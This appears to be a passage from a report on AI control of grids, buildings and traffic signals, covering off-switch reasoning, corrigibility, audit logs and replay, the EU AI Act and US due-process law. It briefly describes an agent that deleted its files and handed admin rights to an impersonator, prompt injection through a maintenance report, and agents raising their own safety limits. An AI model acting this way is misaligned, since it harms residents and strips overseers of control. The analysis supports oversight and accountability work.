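The off-switch calculation changes as well. Suppose the AI has to decide whether to disconnect the feeder to keep the grid running. The payoffs are as before, except that if the disconnection was needed and nobody makes it, the loss is 50. Doing nothing is then worth 0.7 × (−50) = −35. If a perfect overseer answers in time with probability *r*, and no answer means no action, deferring is worth

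7*r* − 35(1 − *r*) = 42*r* − 35

This beats the 1 from acting immediately only if *r* is above 36/42, or about 86 per cent. No dispatcher could reach that rate with only a few seconds to answer. As with relay settings, engineers have to decide in advance the order in which to disconnect feeders, after checking who on them depends on a ventilator.

### Developers' rules on irreversible actions

Language-model agents also get guidance from documents that describe how their developers want them to behave, such as the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or shut down AI systems. For long autonomous tasks, it advises special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Since waiting can seriously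 delay a task, it also suggests making choices clear and reversible so that work can continue. This reasoning is similar to the feeder calculation but doesn't use numbers.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the company's models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and to control and communicate their side effects. It also bars them from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

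These rules describe intended behaviour but don't guarantee it. Perez also examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are separate documents about managing severe risks. He found that none includes a design commitment to interruptibility, meaning that authorised people can pause, redirect or stop a system while it is acting. None provides for halting a model already running.

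The behaviour rules are also too general for a control room. The phrase "potentially destructive" covers deleting a database, but a language model may not apply it to a two-degree setpoint change in a frail person's flat. An operator who connects a language model to equipment should therefore supply a list of the actions that need confirmation on that site. The rules have no effect on a reinforcement-learning controller like the one in the Luo trial, which takes measurements as input, not instructions.

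### Whom a corrigible controller obeys

If all these methods worked perfectly, the controller would stop on command, request human input when uncertain and avoid irreversible acts, but it would still act on the operator's behalf.

In the off-switch game, the payoffs are those of the person who holds the switch. The +10 for disconnecting a damaged line might be its value to the utility. Suppose that one in twenty such disconnections also harms a customer who depends on a ventilator, a harm of 300 that the utility's figures leave out. The expected harm is 0.7 × 0.05 × 300 = 10.5. Deferring to the utility's perfect overseer is still worth 7 to the utility, but the total is −3.5 when it includes the harm to the customer, even though the AI has deferred correctly and the overseer has made no mistake by the utility's standard.

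Xcel's locked thermostats obeyed the utility in the same way, and a more corrigible AI would have kept the lock on just as reliably.

A controller that obeyed everybody would create other problems. Two tenants may want different temperatures, and a pedestrian shouldn't be able to turn a signal green by asking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

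*Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that an agent may serve a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and a user at the same time, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. A tenant may be none of these. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider the wellbeing of people it doesn't take instructions from, but treat their instructions as information, not commands. An agent following this guidance might usefully pass on a tenant's complaint about the heat, but the guidance doesn't oblige the landlord to answer.

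An affected person needs a right that the operator has to respect, and someone has to grant it through a contract, a regulation or a setting in the equipment. A landlord could, for example, program the controller to restore cooling immediately when a resident reports a medical need. This would serve the resident well, but only because the landlord agreed, and the landlord could change the setting the next day.

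Corrigibility also does not address effects that have already occurred. The five requirements that Soares and colleagues set do not include repairing earlier harm or keeping a record of it. An operator who notices that a corrigible AI has been overheating a flat can retrain it without resistance. But if the retraining replaces the old policy and nobody keeps a copy, the resident may find it harder to prove what the AI did.

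## Reconstructing what the controller did

Suppose a resident complains that an AI overheated her flat one night in July. By the time anyone investigates, the flat has cooled and a controller that retrains daily has a new policy, so she has to rely on records. To show that the AI's decision caused the harm, somebody has to establish five things:

1. What the system sensed
2. What it commanded
3. What the equipment did
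4. Whether a person or a safety device overrode the command
5. What would have happened otherwise

The answers determine who is at fault. If the AI called for cooling and the valve stuck, the problem is maintenance. If a caretaker's forgotten override kept the valve shut, the AI's command had no effect. An investigator with good records can answer the first four questions directly, but the fifth needs a calculation, because no record shows what would have happened that night if the AI had chosen differently.

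### Records that already exist

Power grids have the most precise records. A *sequence-of-events recorder* logs when each circuit breaker opened or closed. A *fault recorder* stores the voltage and current waveforms around a fault, and a *dynamic disturbance recorder* tracks slower swings across the grid. According to NERC (2023), which sets reliability standards for North American grids, synchronised breaker times and waveforms let engineers reconstruct a disturbance precisely.

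The recording rules grew out of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, after which investigators called for time-synchronised recorders. A NERC petition presents the recording standard PRC-002-2 as a way to carry out the investigators' recommendations. That version requires clocks to stay within 2 milliseconds of universal time and fault recorders to take at least 16 samples per cycle. But owners only have to keep the data retrievable for ten days, and NERC doesn't require recorders at every point on the high-voltage grid. The standard usually doesn't cover the feeder that supplies a street.

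Solar farms, batteries and other equipment that connects through inverters now have a similar standard, PRC-028-1. Ianni explains in *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals* that it took effect on 1 April 2025, with phased compliance deadlines.

Many modern traffic-signal controllers keep a log with times to a tenth of a second. It shows when a detector registered a car, when a pedestrian pressed the button and when each green began. It also shows why a conventional controller ended a green: there was a gap in traffic, the green reached its maximum length, or the coordination plan forced it to end. If a learned controller ends greens by using the same command as the coordination plan, the log will show them all as forced ends and won't show why the AI chose those moments.

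Building trend logs are much coarser. They typically store a value every five or fifteen minutes, or when it changes by a set amount, and many overwrite the oldest entries when full. A log with room for 1,000 samples holds about ten days of data at fifteen-minute intervals. An AI on a five-minute cycle would send three sets of commands for each sample.

| Record | Typical time resolution | What it omits about an AI decision |
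|---|---|---|
| Grid event and fault recorders | Milliseconds | The AI's inputs, and often who sent the command |
| Traffic-signal log | 0.1 seconds | Why a learned controller ended the green |
| Building trend log | 5 to 15 minutes | Short-lived commands, and which priority level was in control |

Investigators also have to line up the times in these records. Suppose a grid recorder shows a breaker opening at 17:05:02.4, and the AI's own log shows the command to open it at 17:05:03. Either a protective relay, not the AI, opened the breaker, or the clock on the AI's computer was a second fast. Investigators can't tell which happened unless the recorder and the computer were set to a common clock.

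### What an AI record has to add

Zhang and colleagues point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the grid's sequence-of-events record. Their A-CPES framework includes a module that saves a snapshot of the AI's inputs, the material it retrieved, the model version and the random seed. Because an agent may relax some constraints, the record also needs to include the constraints in force at the time. CISA says logs should identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines.

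| Item | What an investigator can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | What the AI sensed | 22 °C from a stuck thermometer |
| Retrieved material | What else it read | An outdated list of customers on ventilators |
| Model version | Which policy made the decision | Tuesday's policy, since replaced |
| Random seed | Which random choices the software made | The candidate settings it compared |
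| Active constraints | Which limits applied | A limit of 35 °C that an agent had raised from 32 |
| Distinct identity | Who sent the command | The AI, working through a dispatcher's account |

For a controller like the one in the Luo trial, most of this takes little storage. Fifty sensor readings every five minutes come to about 2.6 million numbers in six months, or 21 megabytes at eight bytes each. The candidates take the most space, since 100,000 lists of twelve settings make 1.2 million numbers at every step. If the software draws them from a random number generator, the operator can store the seed instead and regenerate them later. The operator would also have to keep about 180 versions of the model, one for each day's retraining.

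A language-model agent needs a more detailed record. Zhang and colleagues propose labeling everything it reads by source and security zone, and grading text separately from measurements. An agent can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction, and attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*. If an agent issued a command because a maintenance report contained the words "disconnect feeder 12", the label would help an investigator trace the command to the report.

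The snapshot should also include the agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues predict that accumulated experience will turn into working practices that nobody approved and that never trigger an alarm. They would also keep a separate ledger of the agent's promises, each tied to one physical quantity, because several agents might otherwise promise the same battery's capacity to different buyers. The promised reserve would then not actually be available, even though each agent's own log would look correct.

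CISA's example of an audit trail contains timestamps, inputs and outputs, but it is for a system that predicts maintenance needs and can only read data. For an AI in direct control, an operator also has to record what the equipment did, because a valve may not open when the AI commands it to.

Even a complete technical log can give a false picture of human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that inputs, outputs and model versions don't capture how people delegated work to an AI or whether they really supervised it. For example, a log might show that a dispatcher approved a disconnection without showing that the dispatcher had only two seconds to read the plan after it appeared on the screen.

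### Running the same decision again

With these records, an investigator can try to *replay* the decision by running the software again on the stored inputs. A learned controller with frozen weights should give the same commands for the same inputs and seed, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

Language models are harder to replay. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into the models' output. Fixing the seed may not remove it, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a run may not repeat exactly on either a remote service or a local installation. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may also have changed it since the original run. *Pollard* (2026), which describes a control and replay system for agents, therefore treats later reruns of hosted models as new experiments. *NovaFabric* (September 2026), which describes a recording tool,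 guarantees identical output only if the original run was deterministic and the operator still has the same model weights, data and software environment.

Another approach is to store the model's answers. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each answer under a *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole request. During a replay, the software looks up the stored answer instead of calling the model again. This reproduces the original run reliably, but it isn't enough alone to answer the fifth question. Changing one sensor reading in a request changes the hash, so no stored answer matches and somebody has to run the model again.

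### A disputed disconnection

In this invented case, a grid operator is short of reserves and orders a utility to cut at least 5 MW within ten minutes. The utility's AI scores three feeders by the harm that disconnecting each would cause, then disconnects the lowest-scoring feeder that would free enough power. It chooses feeder A, and a pharmacy there loses its insulin. The pharmacist later learns that the meter on feeder B showed 4.6 MW when the true load was 5.4 MW.

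| Feeder | Estimated harm | Load the AI read | Load in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6.0 MW | 6.0 MW |
| B | 25 | 4.6 MW, too little | 5.4 MW |
| C | 55 | 5.2 MW | 5.2 MW |
| **The AI's choice** | | **A** | **B** |

The investigator first replays the decision with nothing changed. If the AI doesn't choose A again, the record is incomplete or the AI behaves randomly, so a single further run would prove little. If it does choose A, the investigator corrects only the reading for B and runs the decision again. The AI now chooses B, which supports the pharmacist's claim that the faulty meter led to the disconnection. If the AI had still chosen A, that claim would be much weaker.

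If the AI is a language-model agent, the investigator has to run both versions many times. Suppose it disconnects A in 90 of 100 runs with the faulty reading and in 20 of 100 with the correct one. At most 20 of the 90 disconnections would have happened anyway, so at least 70 of them, or 78 per cent, happened because of the fault. This assumes that the agent behaves in the reruns as it did that evening, which is doubtful if the vendor has since updated the model.

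Current replay tools may also mishandle the changed reading. An October paper on the same recording tool, *NovaFabric* (2026), lists an experimental mode for such "what if" tests. In this mode, the rest of the run responds if the investigator changes an answer from the model, but a change to what a tool returned appears only in the output record. An agent that reads feeder B's meter through a tool would therefore not react to the corrected figure.

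The agent might also do something new once it sees the correct load, such as asking whether a crew is working on feeder B. The original record contains no answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends setting a rule for such cases in advance, since an investigator who improvised answers could steer the result.

### Why the replay doesn't settle the cause

The replay should correct every figure that depended on the faulty meter. For example, the AI may also have read the substation's total load. If the substation calculated that total from the three feeder meters, it was 15.8 MW and would have been 16.6 MW with a working meter. If the investigator corrects only feeder B's reading, the AI receives figures that don't add up and may react to the mismatch.

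The replay also ends at the controller's command, so it doesn't show how the grid would have responded. Feeder B's breaker might have jammed, or the shortage might have grown until the utility had to disconnect A as well. Engineers need a grid simulation to test these possibilities, and its results depend on the assumptions built into it.

More than one error can pass the same test. Suppose the customer list omitted the pharmacy's medicine store, and including it would have raised feeder A's harm score to 60. The AI would then have chosen C, even with the faulty meter. Correcting either error would have spared the pharmacy, so the replay doesn't show how to divide the blame between the people who maintained the meter and those who kept the list.

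The two sides may also disagree about what "otherwise" means. The pharmacist compares the decision with what the AI would have done with a working meter. The utility might compare it with the fixed rota it used before it bought the AI. If feeder A was next on that rota, the pharmacy would have lost power under the old system too. Both comparisons are accurate, and choosing between them is a legal or moral question rather than a technical one.

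### What utilities could reconstruct in 2026

Few utilities may be able to attempt a replay. In October 2026, Wilden cited an expert who thought most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement, but it is plausible because the grid's existing recorders weren't built to store an AI's inputs.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls this an audit. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes it as an inquiry that begins with inventories written by the utilities. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common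 governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports are due twice a year and must state the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

These accounts date from September, before the first deadline, so they contain no findings. They mention uses such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and serving customers, but none in which an AI opens breakers.

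An inventory would help a customer learn whether a utility uses AI for a particular job. The commission's definition covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. But a utility could file a complete inventory and still be unable to explain a single disconnection. The commission could check for this by picking one past decision at each utility and asking for the inputs, the command, the equipment's response and any override.

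### How long the logs last in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI that only reduces an office's energy bill probably doesn't count as high-risk. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027.

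Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of logging, which include identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system after its sale. The article requires much less than a record that somebody could replay. *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide from the company BAUER GROUP, lists minimum contents for the logs, including the names of the people who provide oversight. In the Act, however, that list applies to remote biometric identification, so a grid operator has to decide for itself what to log.

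Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says that providers, the companies that supply the AI, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the AI. The software company Flux Point Studios notes that a separate rule requires a system's documentation to be kept for ten years. A year after an incident, an investigator might therefore find a full description of how the AI was meant to work but no record of what it did. Anyone who suspects that an AI harmed them should ask the operator in writing, as early as possible, to preserve the logs.

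### Who gets to see them

The records that would help the pharmacist could also help an attacker. CISA warns that gathering operational data in one place lets attackers plan more targeted damage, that measurements can reveal patterns of activity, and that a model trained on those measurements may retain that information. The snapshot from the disputed disconnection would show the load on every feeder and perhaps the addresses of customers on ventilators.

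Logs from homes raise a privacy problem even without an attacker, because a record of temperatures and movement shows when people sleep and when the flat is empty. Deleting the record quickly protects the residents, but it also destroys evidence a resident may need to prove that the AI overheated the flat.

A utility could give the pharmacist an extract of the record showing the time and source of the command, the loads and harm scores of the three feeders, and any override. An independent expert could examine the full record in confidence. The pharmacist would still have to trust that nobody at the utility had edited the record first.

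*Pollard* partly solves this problem by publishing hashes of the raw records while keeping the records themselves private. If the utility sent the regulator a hash of its record on the evening of the disconnection, the expert could recalculate the hash months later, and any edit to the record would produce a different one. A matching hash can't show that the record was complete when the utility made it, or that the meter was right.

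Sometimes the utility doesn't hold the logs because the AI runs on a vendor's cloud. CISA advises operators to specify audit capabilities in their cloud contracts. Without such a clause, the pharmacist could persuade the utility to open its records and find that the important ones belong to the vendor.

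## Legal challenge after a decision has taken effect

Even if a complete record shows that a faulty meter led the utility's AI to disconnect the pharmacy, the pharmacist still has no insulin or money, and to get either she has to find someone with a legal duty to respond. Laws about AI mostly address an earlier stage, by requiring that certain systems can be stopped. They do less for people once a decision has taken effect, so she would depend mainly on older law about utilities, data, products and government.

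### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state for a power feeder or a road junction, so providers have to work that out. Reversing an output changes the command but doesn't undo its physical effects.

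Perez points out that the provider must supply the button and that the deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns the people who may press it. No public authority has the power to use it. Authorities can require a company to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system, but they may give the company up to fifteen working days to do so, and an overheating flat can become dangerous within hours.

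These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, as the Commission had proposed the previous November.

| AI system | When the stop-button duty starts |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed high-risk use, such as road traffic or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a lift | 2 August 2028 |
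| Older system intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Any other older system | Only after a significant change in its design |

The rule in the last row could matter for decades, because grid and building equipment stays in service that long. A provider that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a design change. If it doesn't, a controller like the one in the Luo trial could replace its policy every day and remain exempt.

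### Which controllers count as high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic, heating and electricity. The July regulation narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

That exception may matter more than the rule. Cooling software is probably exempt in an ordinary office. It may also be exempt in a hospital, even though patients could die if it failed, because point 2 doesn't list cooling. A district heating network is more likely to fall within point 2.

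The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of AI systems that the Commission would or wouldn't classify as high-risk. An AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic without changing anything isn't, nor is one that forecasts electricity demand. The distinction is roughly between direct control and advisory use.

The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. An AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not high-risk, because it only gives the operator more information for the decision. Many real products would fit both descriptions. None of the examples covers an AI that disconnects feeders itself, although the failure of such a system could clearly endanger people.

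The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines also require the organisation using the AI to be a "critical entity" designated by its government under a separate EU directive. Two neighbouring utilities could therefore run identical software, and only one would need the stop button. The examples and conditions in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) may change, and they aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

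### The shutdown duty that Montana removed

Montana came close to passing a more direct rule. The original title of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) referred to "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure under AI control. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the rule would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

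Legislators removed this duty before the bill passed. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) only requires an operator to write a reasonable risk-management policy after it starts using the system. The section sets no deadline for the policy, and a plan already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The operator has to consider recognised guidance on AI risk, which may recommend a way to deactivate the system, but doesn't have to install one.

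A section of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the Act does not define that term. Disconnecting a power feeder would presumably qualify, while raising a building's temperature setpoint by half a degree might not, even if many of the residents are frail.

The act's main purpose is to protect the use of computers from government restrictions. It allows such restrictions only if they are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana city that wanted to require a stop button on AI-controlled traffic signals might have to meet this test if a private company owned the system. The city would have a good argument, because the act limits interference with lawful private use and a junction is a public danger, but would have to make it in court.

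### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found that seven contain a binding stopping requirement. He counted a provision if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required the capacity to halt.

| Instrument | Who can or must stop what |
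|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The operator's overseers can stop a running system, and authorities can take it off the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and agencies can require this too |
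| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation, after an investigation |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Regulators can order a company to suspend a service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Companies must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and regulators can order a stop |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

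Only the first three apply to a system in operation. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete because it gives duties to companies and powers to agencies, but both apply only after a serious incident. Korea's emergency shutdown suits physical equipment better because officials can use it before anyone is hurt. Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds the power and none has a dedicated organisation to use it.

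None of the forty fully explains how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may start again. Every power in the table belongs to a company or a public body. A tenant or pedestrian can ask one to act but can't force it to. Some proposals would give residents such a power directly.

The survey probably understates the law that applies to grids and traffic because Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate existing activities that now use AI. His count would exclude a utility regulator's power to order a company to reconnect a customer for the same reason, although that power applies whether a clerk or an AI ordered the disconnection. Montana's law isn't among the forty either, but including it would not have raised the total, since it no longer requires a way to stop anything.

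### Explanations that infrastructure operators don't owe

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, but it excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, point 2. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

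A job applicant whom an AI helped to reject can therefore demand an explanation, but a pedestrian stranded in the middle of a road by an AI-controlled signal can't, even though the Commission treats such a signal as high-risk in its examples.

One reason for an exclusion is that a single feeder disconnection can affect thousands of people. Another is that a detailed account of how an AI ranks feeders could help an attacker. But these reasons support a short or partly confidential explanation rather than none, and they are weak when the AI acts on a single home.

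Removing the exclusion might not be enough. Article 86 applies to a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of" the AI's output, which fits advisory use well. When the AI controls the system directly, nobody at the utility takes a separate decision after that output. A court could reasonably treat the utility's choice to connect the AI as adopting all its commands, but the utility would probably dispute this.

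Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, describe the human oversight, and plan what to do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The Act again exempts infrastructure under point 2.

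This exemption may hurt residents more than the missing explanation does. A utility that had to list the affected groups would probably notice customers with ventilators before the first disconnection. It would also have to set up a complaints procedure while it still had time to design one.

Article 26 of the Act still helps a little. It requires those who use a listed high-risk system to tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them, with no exception for infrastructure. That duty also starts in December 2027. But point 2 systems go into a national register instead of the EU's public database, so a resident can't rely on the database to find out what her utility uses.

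### Complaints, data rights and defective software

Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* reproduces this right, which has no exception for infrastructure. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that companies as well as individuals can complain, and neither has to show a specific interest. A neighbour or a charity could therefore complain on a frail resident's behalf.

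The AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly, has an online complaint form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that complaints about other systems go to national authorities, which would handle most complaints about building or grid controllers.

The Article 85 right to complain took effect in August 2026, but the Article 14 duty to provide a stop button starts more than a year later. Until then, a resident can't claim that a controller without a stop button breaches Article 14. Even then, the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and Article 85 doesn't entitle the resident to money or restored service.

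The European Commission's *Recital 170* describes the complaint as an addition to existing remedies under EU and national law. Data protection law is the most useful of these when an AI makes a decision about an identifiable person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The operator needs a justification, such as the person's explicit consent or a contract that requires the decision. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

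The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A tenant could ask for the same kind of explanation if a utility's AI limited her heating because of her payment history.

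These rights fit a feeder disconnection less well. The AI ranks power lines, and the pharmacist loses power because of where her shop is. She could argue that the utility's list of vulnerable customers contained personal data and that an error in it led to the decision. But if the entry described a company, the GDPR probably wouldn't protect it.

Product liability may help people who can identify a defective AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if this is likely and the technology is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving it.

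The directive covers injury and property damage, except damage to property used only for business. A diabetic whose insulin spoils in her own fridge could claim under the directive, but the pharmacist would have to rely on national law or her contract, even though her loss may be much larger.

### The US federal policy on appeals

A US federal policy expressly covers people harmed by the government's AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. Under the memorandum, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions in electrical grids, traffic control and similar infrastructure.

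Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. They must also give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

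The memorandum's appeal rule is better for an affected person than the AI Act's because it has no special exception for infrastructure. But it applies only "when appropriate", which gives an agency considerable room to decide that nobody can usefully appeal against a traffic signal's timing. The memorandum instructs agencies and doesn't clearly give residents rights they can enforce in court.

It also covers few of the systems that most Americans encounter. It applies to federal office buildings and to the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the north-west. But the utility that supplies a pharmacy is usually a private company, a cooperative or a city department, and a city normally runs the traffic signals outside, so their customers have to rely on other law.

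### When a hearing has to come first

The US Constitution bars government from taking a person's property without due process, which usually includes notice and a chance to be heard. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), which did not involve AI, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a city utility.

Willie and Mary Craft had moved into a house that had been two homes and had two sets of gas and electricity meters. The utility kept sending them two bills, and it cut off their service five times in 1973 while they tried to sort this out. Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices but found nobody who could resolve the dispute.

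Tennessee law allowed the utility to disconnect customers only for a good reason, so the Court treated continued service as the customers' property. It required the utility to tell customers how to dispute a bill and to let them put their case to an employee with the authority to correct a mistake before cutting them off. The Court rejected the utility's argument that customers could go to court instead, because most bills are too small to justify a lawyer and even a temporary loss of an essential service is a "uniquely final deprivation".

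The required hearing could be an informal conversation, as long as the customer spoke to someone who could stop the disconnection. A customer-service chatbot that could explain a bill but not change it would not meet this requirement.

The ruling protects only customers of public utilities. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Court had decided that a private electricity company wasn't acting as the government when it cut off a customer, even though the state regulated it heavily. Customers of private utilities depend on state regulations, many of which also require notice.

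The Court used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the Crafts were due. The test weighs the person's interest, the government's interest, including the cost of an additional safeguard, and the risk of a mistake under the present procedure, including how much the safeguard would reduce that risk. In *Mathews*, the Court had allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding an in-person hearing, because he could submit written evidence beforehand, the decision relied largely on medical reports, and he would receive back payments if he won later.

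The two cases differ largely because back payments can make up for a lost benefit fairly well, but not for a night without heating.

### When the government may act first

The classic case on government action before a hearing is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors believed that 47 barrels of poultry in a company's warehouse had rotted, and they ordered the company to hand them over for destruction. When it refused, the city stopped deliveries to and from the warehouse. The company wanted a hearing before the city destroyed the poultry.

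The Supreme Court sided with the city. It held that the city could destroy rotten food before holding a hearing because the food endangered the public. The company pointed out that the poultry could safely be kept frozen until a hearing, but the Court left the legislature to decide whether to wait. The Court accepted the lack of an earlier hearing partly because the owner could sue afterwards, and the people who had destroyed the food would have to pay if it turned out to have been good.

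This reasoning fits emergency load shedding well, because nobody can hold hearings on which customers should lose power while the grid's frequency is falling. But the case supports acting first only if the people affected have a worthwhile remedy afterward, and the remedy the Court had in mind was a claim for damages.

### Applying the test to an AI's disconnection

Judges usually weigh the three *Mathews* factors in words. In a 1982 case about towing parked cars, Judge Richard Posner treated them as a comparison of costs. An additional safeguard is then worth requiring if

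Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of a mistake, *L* is the loss from a mistaken disconnection, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard plus any harm from waiting.

Suppose a city utility's AI remotely disconnects homes it identifies as having tampered meters, and it is wrong about 4 per cent of them. Having an employee phone each household first would cut the error rate to 1 per cent. A mistaken disconnection costs a household an average of $600 in spoiled food and missed work, so the call would save an average of 0.03 × $600 = $18 per home. If the call costs the utility $10 in staff time and $3 in electricity stolen during the delay, the utility should make it.

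Whether the call is worth making depends on an error rate the utility may not know. If the AI were wrong only 1 per cent of the time and the call halved that, the call would be worth $3 and the utility could skip it. A utility that claims its AI is that accurate should have to show how it measured the accuracy, for example by inspecting a random sample of the homes the AI picked.

Suppose the same AI has to disconnect a feeder serving 3,000 homes because a power station has failed. Even if a check beforehand were worth $18 to each home, it would be worth only $54,000 in total. If waiting for the check raised the chance of a billion-dollar blackout by one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $1 million, so the utility should act first.

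| AI-ordered disconnection | Time available for a check | Likely result under *Mathews* |
|---|---|---|
| One home, for suspected tampering | Days | Notice and a chance to object beforehand |
| A feeder, for repairs next week | Days | Notice and a way to report medical needs, but probably no individual hearings |
| A feeder, because the frequency is falling | Seconds | Disconnection first and review afterwards |

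These are applications of the test rather than rulings, and a court might never reach the balancing. A customer may have a right to keep her service unless she breaks the rules, but that doesn't necessarily include a right to uninterrupted power during a shortage. Courts also don't require individual hearings for general policies. That rule goes back to *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a case about a tax increase for all of Denver. A formula that ranks every feeder in a city looks like a general policy.

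The averages don't show who is at greatest risk. In *Mathews*, the Court wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". If one of the 3,000 homes has a ventilator, a utility could correctly conclude that most customers need no hearing and still kill the person who relies on it.

An emergency justifies disconnecting a feeder without a hearing, but it is a poor reason not to offer one beforehand. Although an AI may need to disconnect the feeder within seconds, the utility chose the ranking months earlier. It could have invited customers to report medical equipment, told them whether it had accepted the report, and let them dispute a refusal. This would cost about as much as the $10 phone call and wouldn't delay the disconnection.

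### Service is back before the case begins

A four-hour power disconnection ends before a customer can find a lawyer. If she then asks a court to order the utility to reconnect her, the case is *moot*, meaning a ruling would no longer change anything for her.

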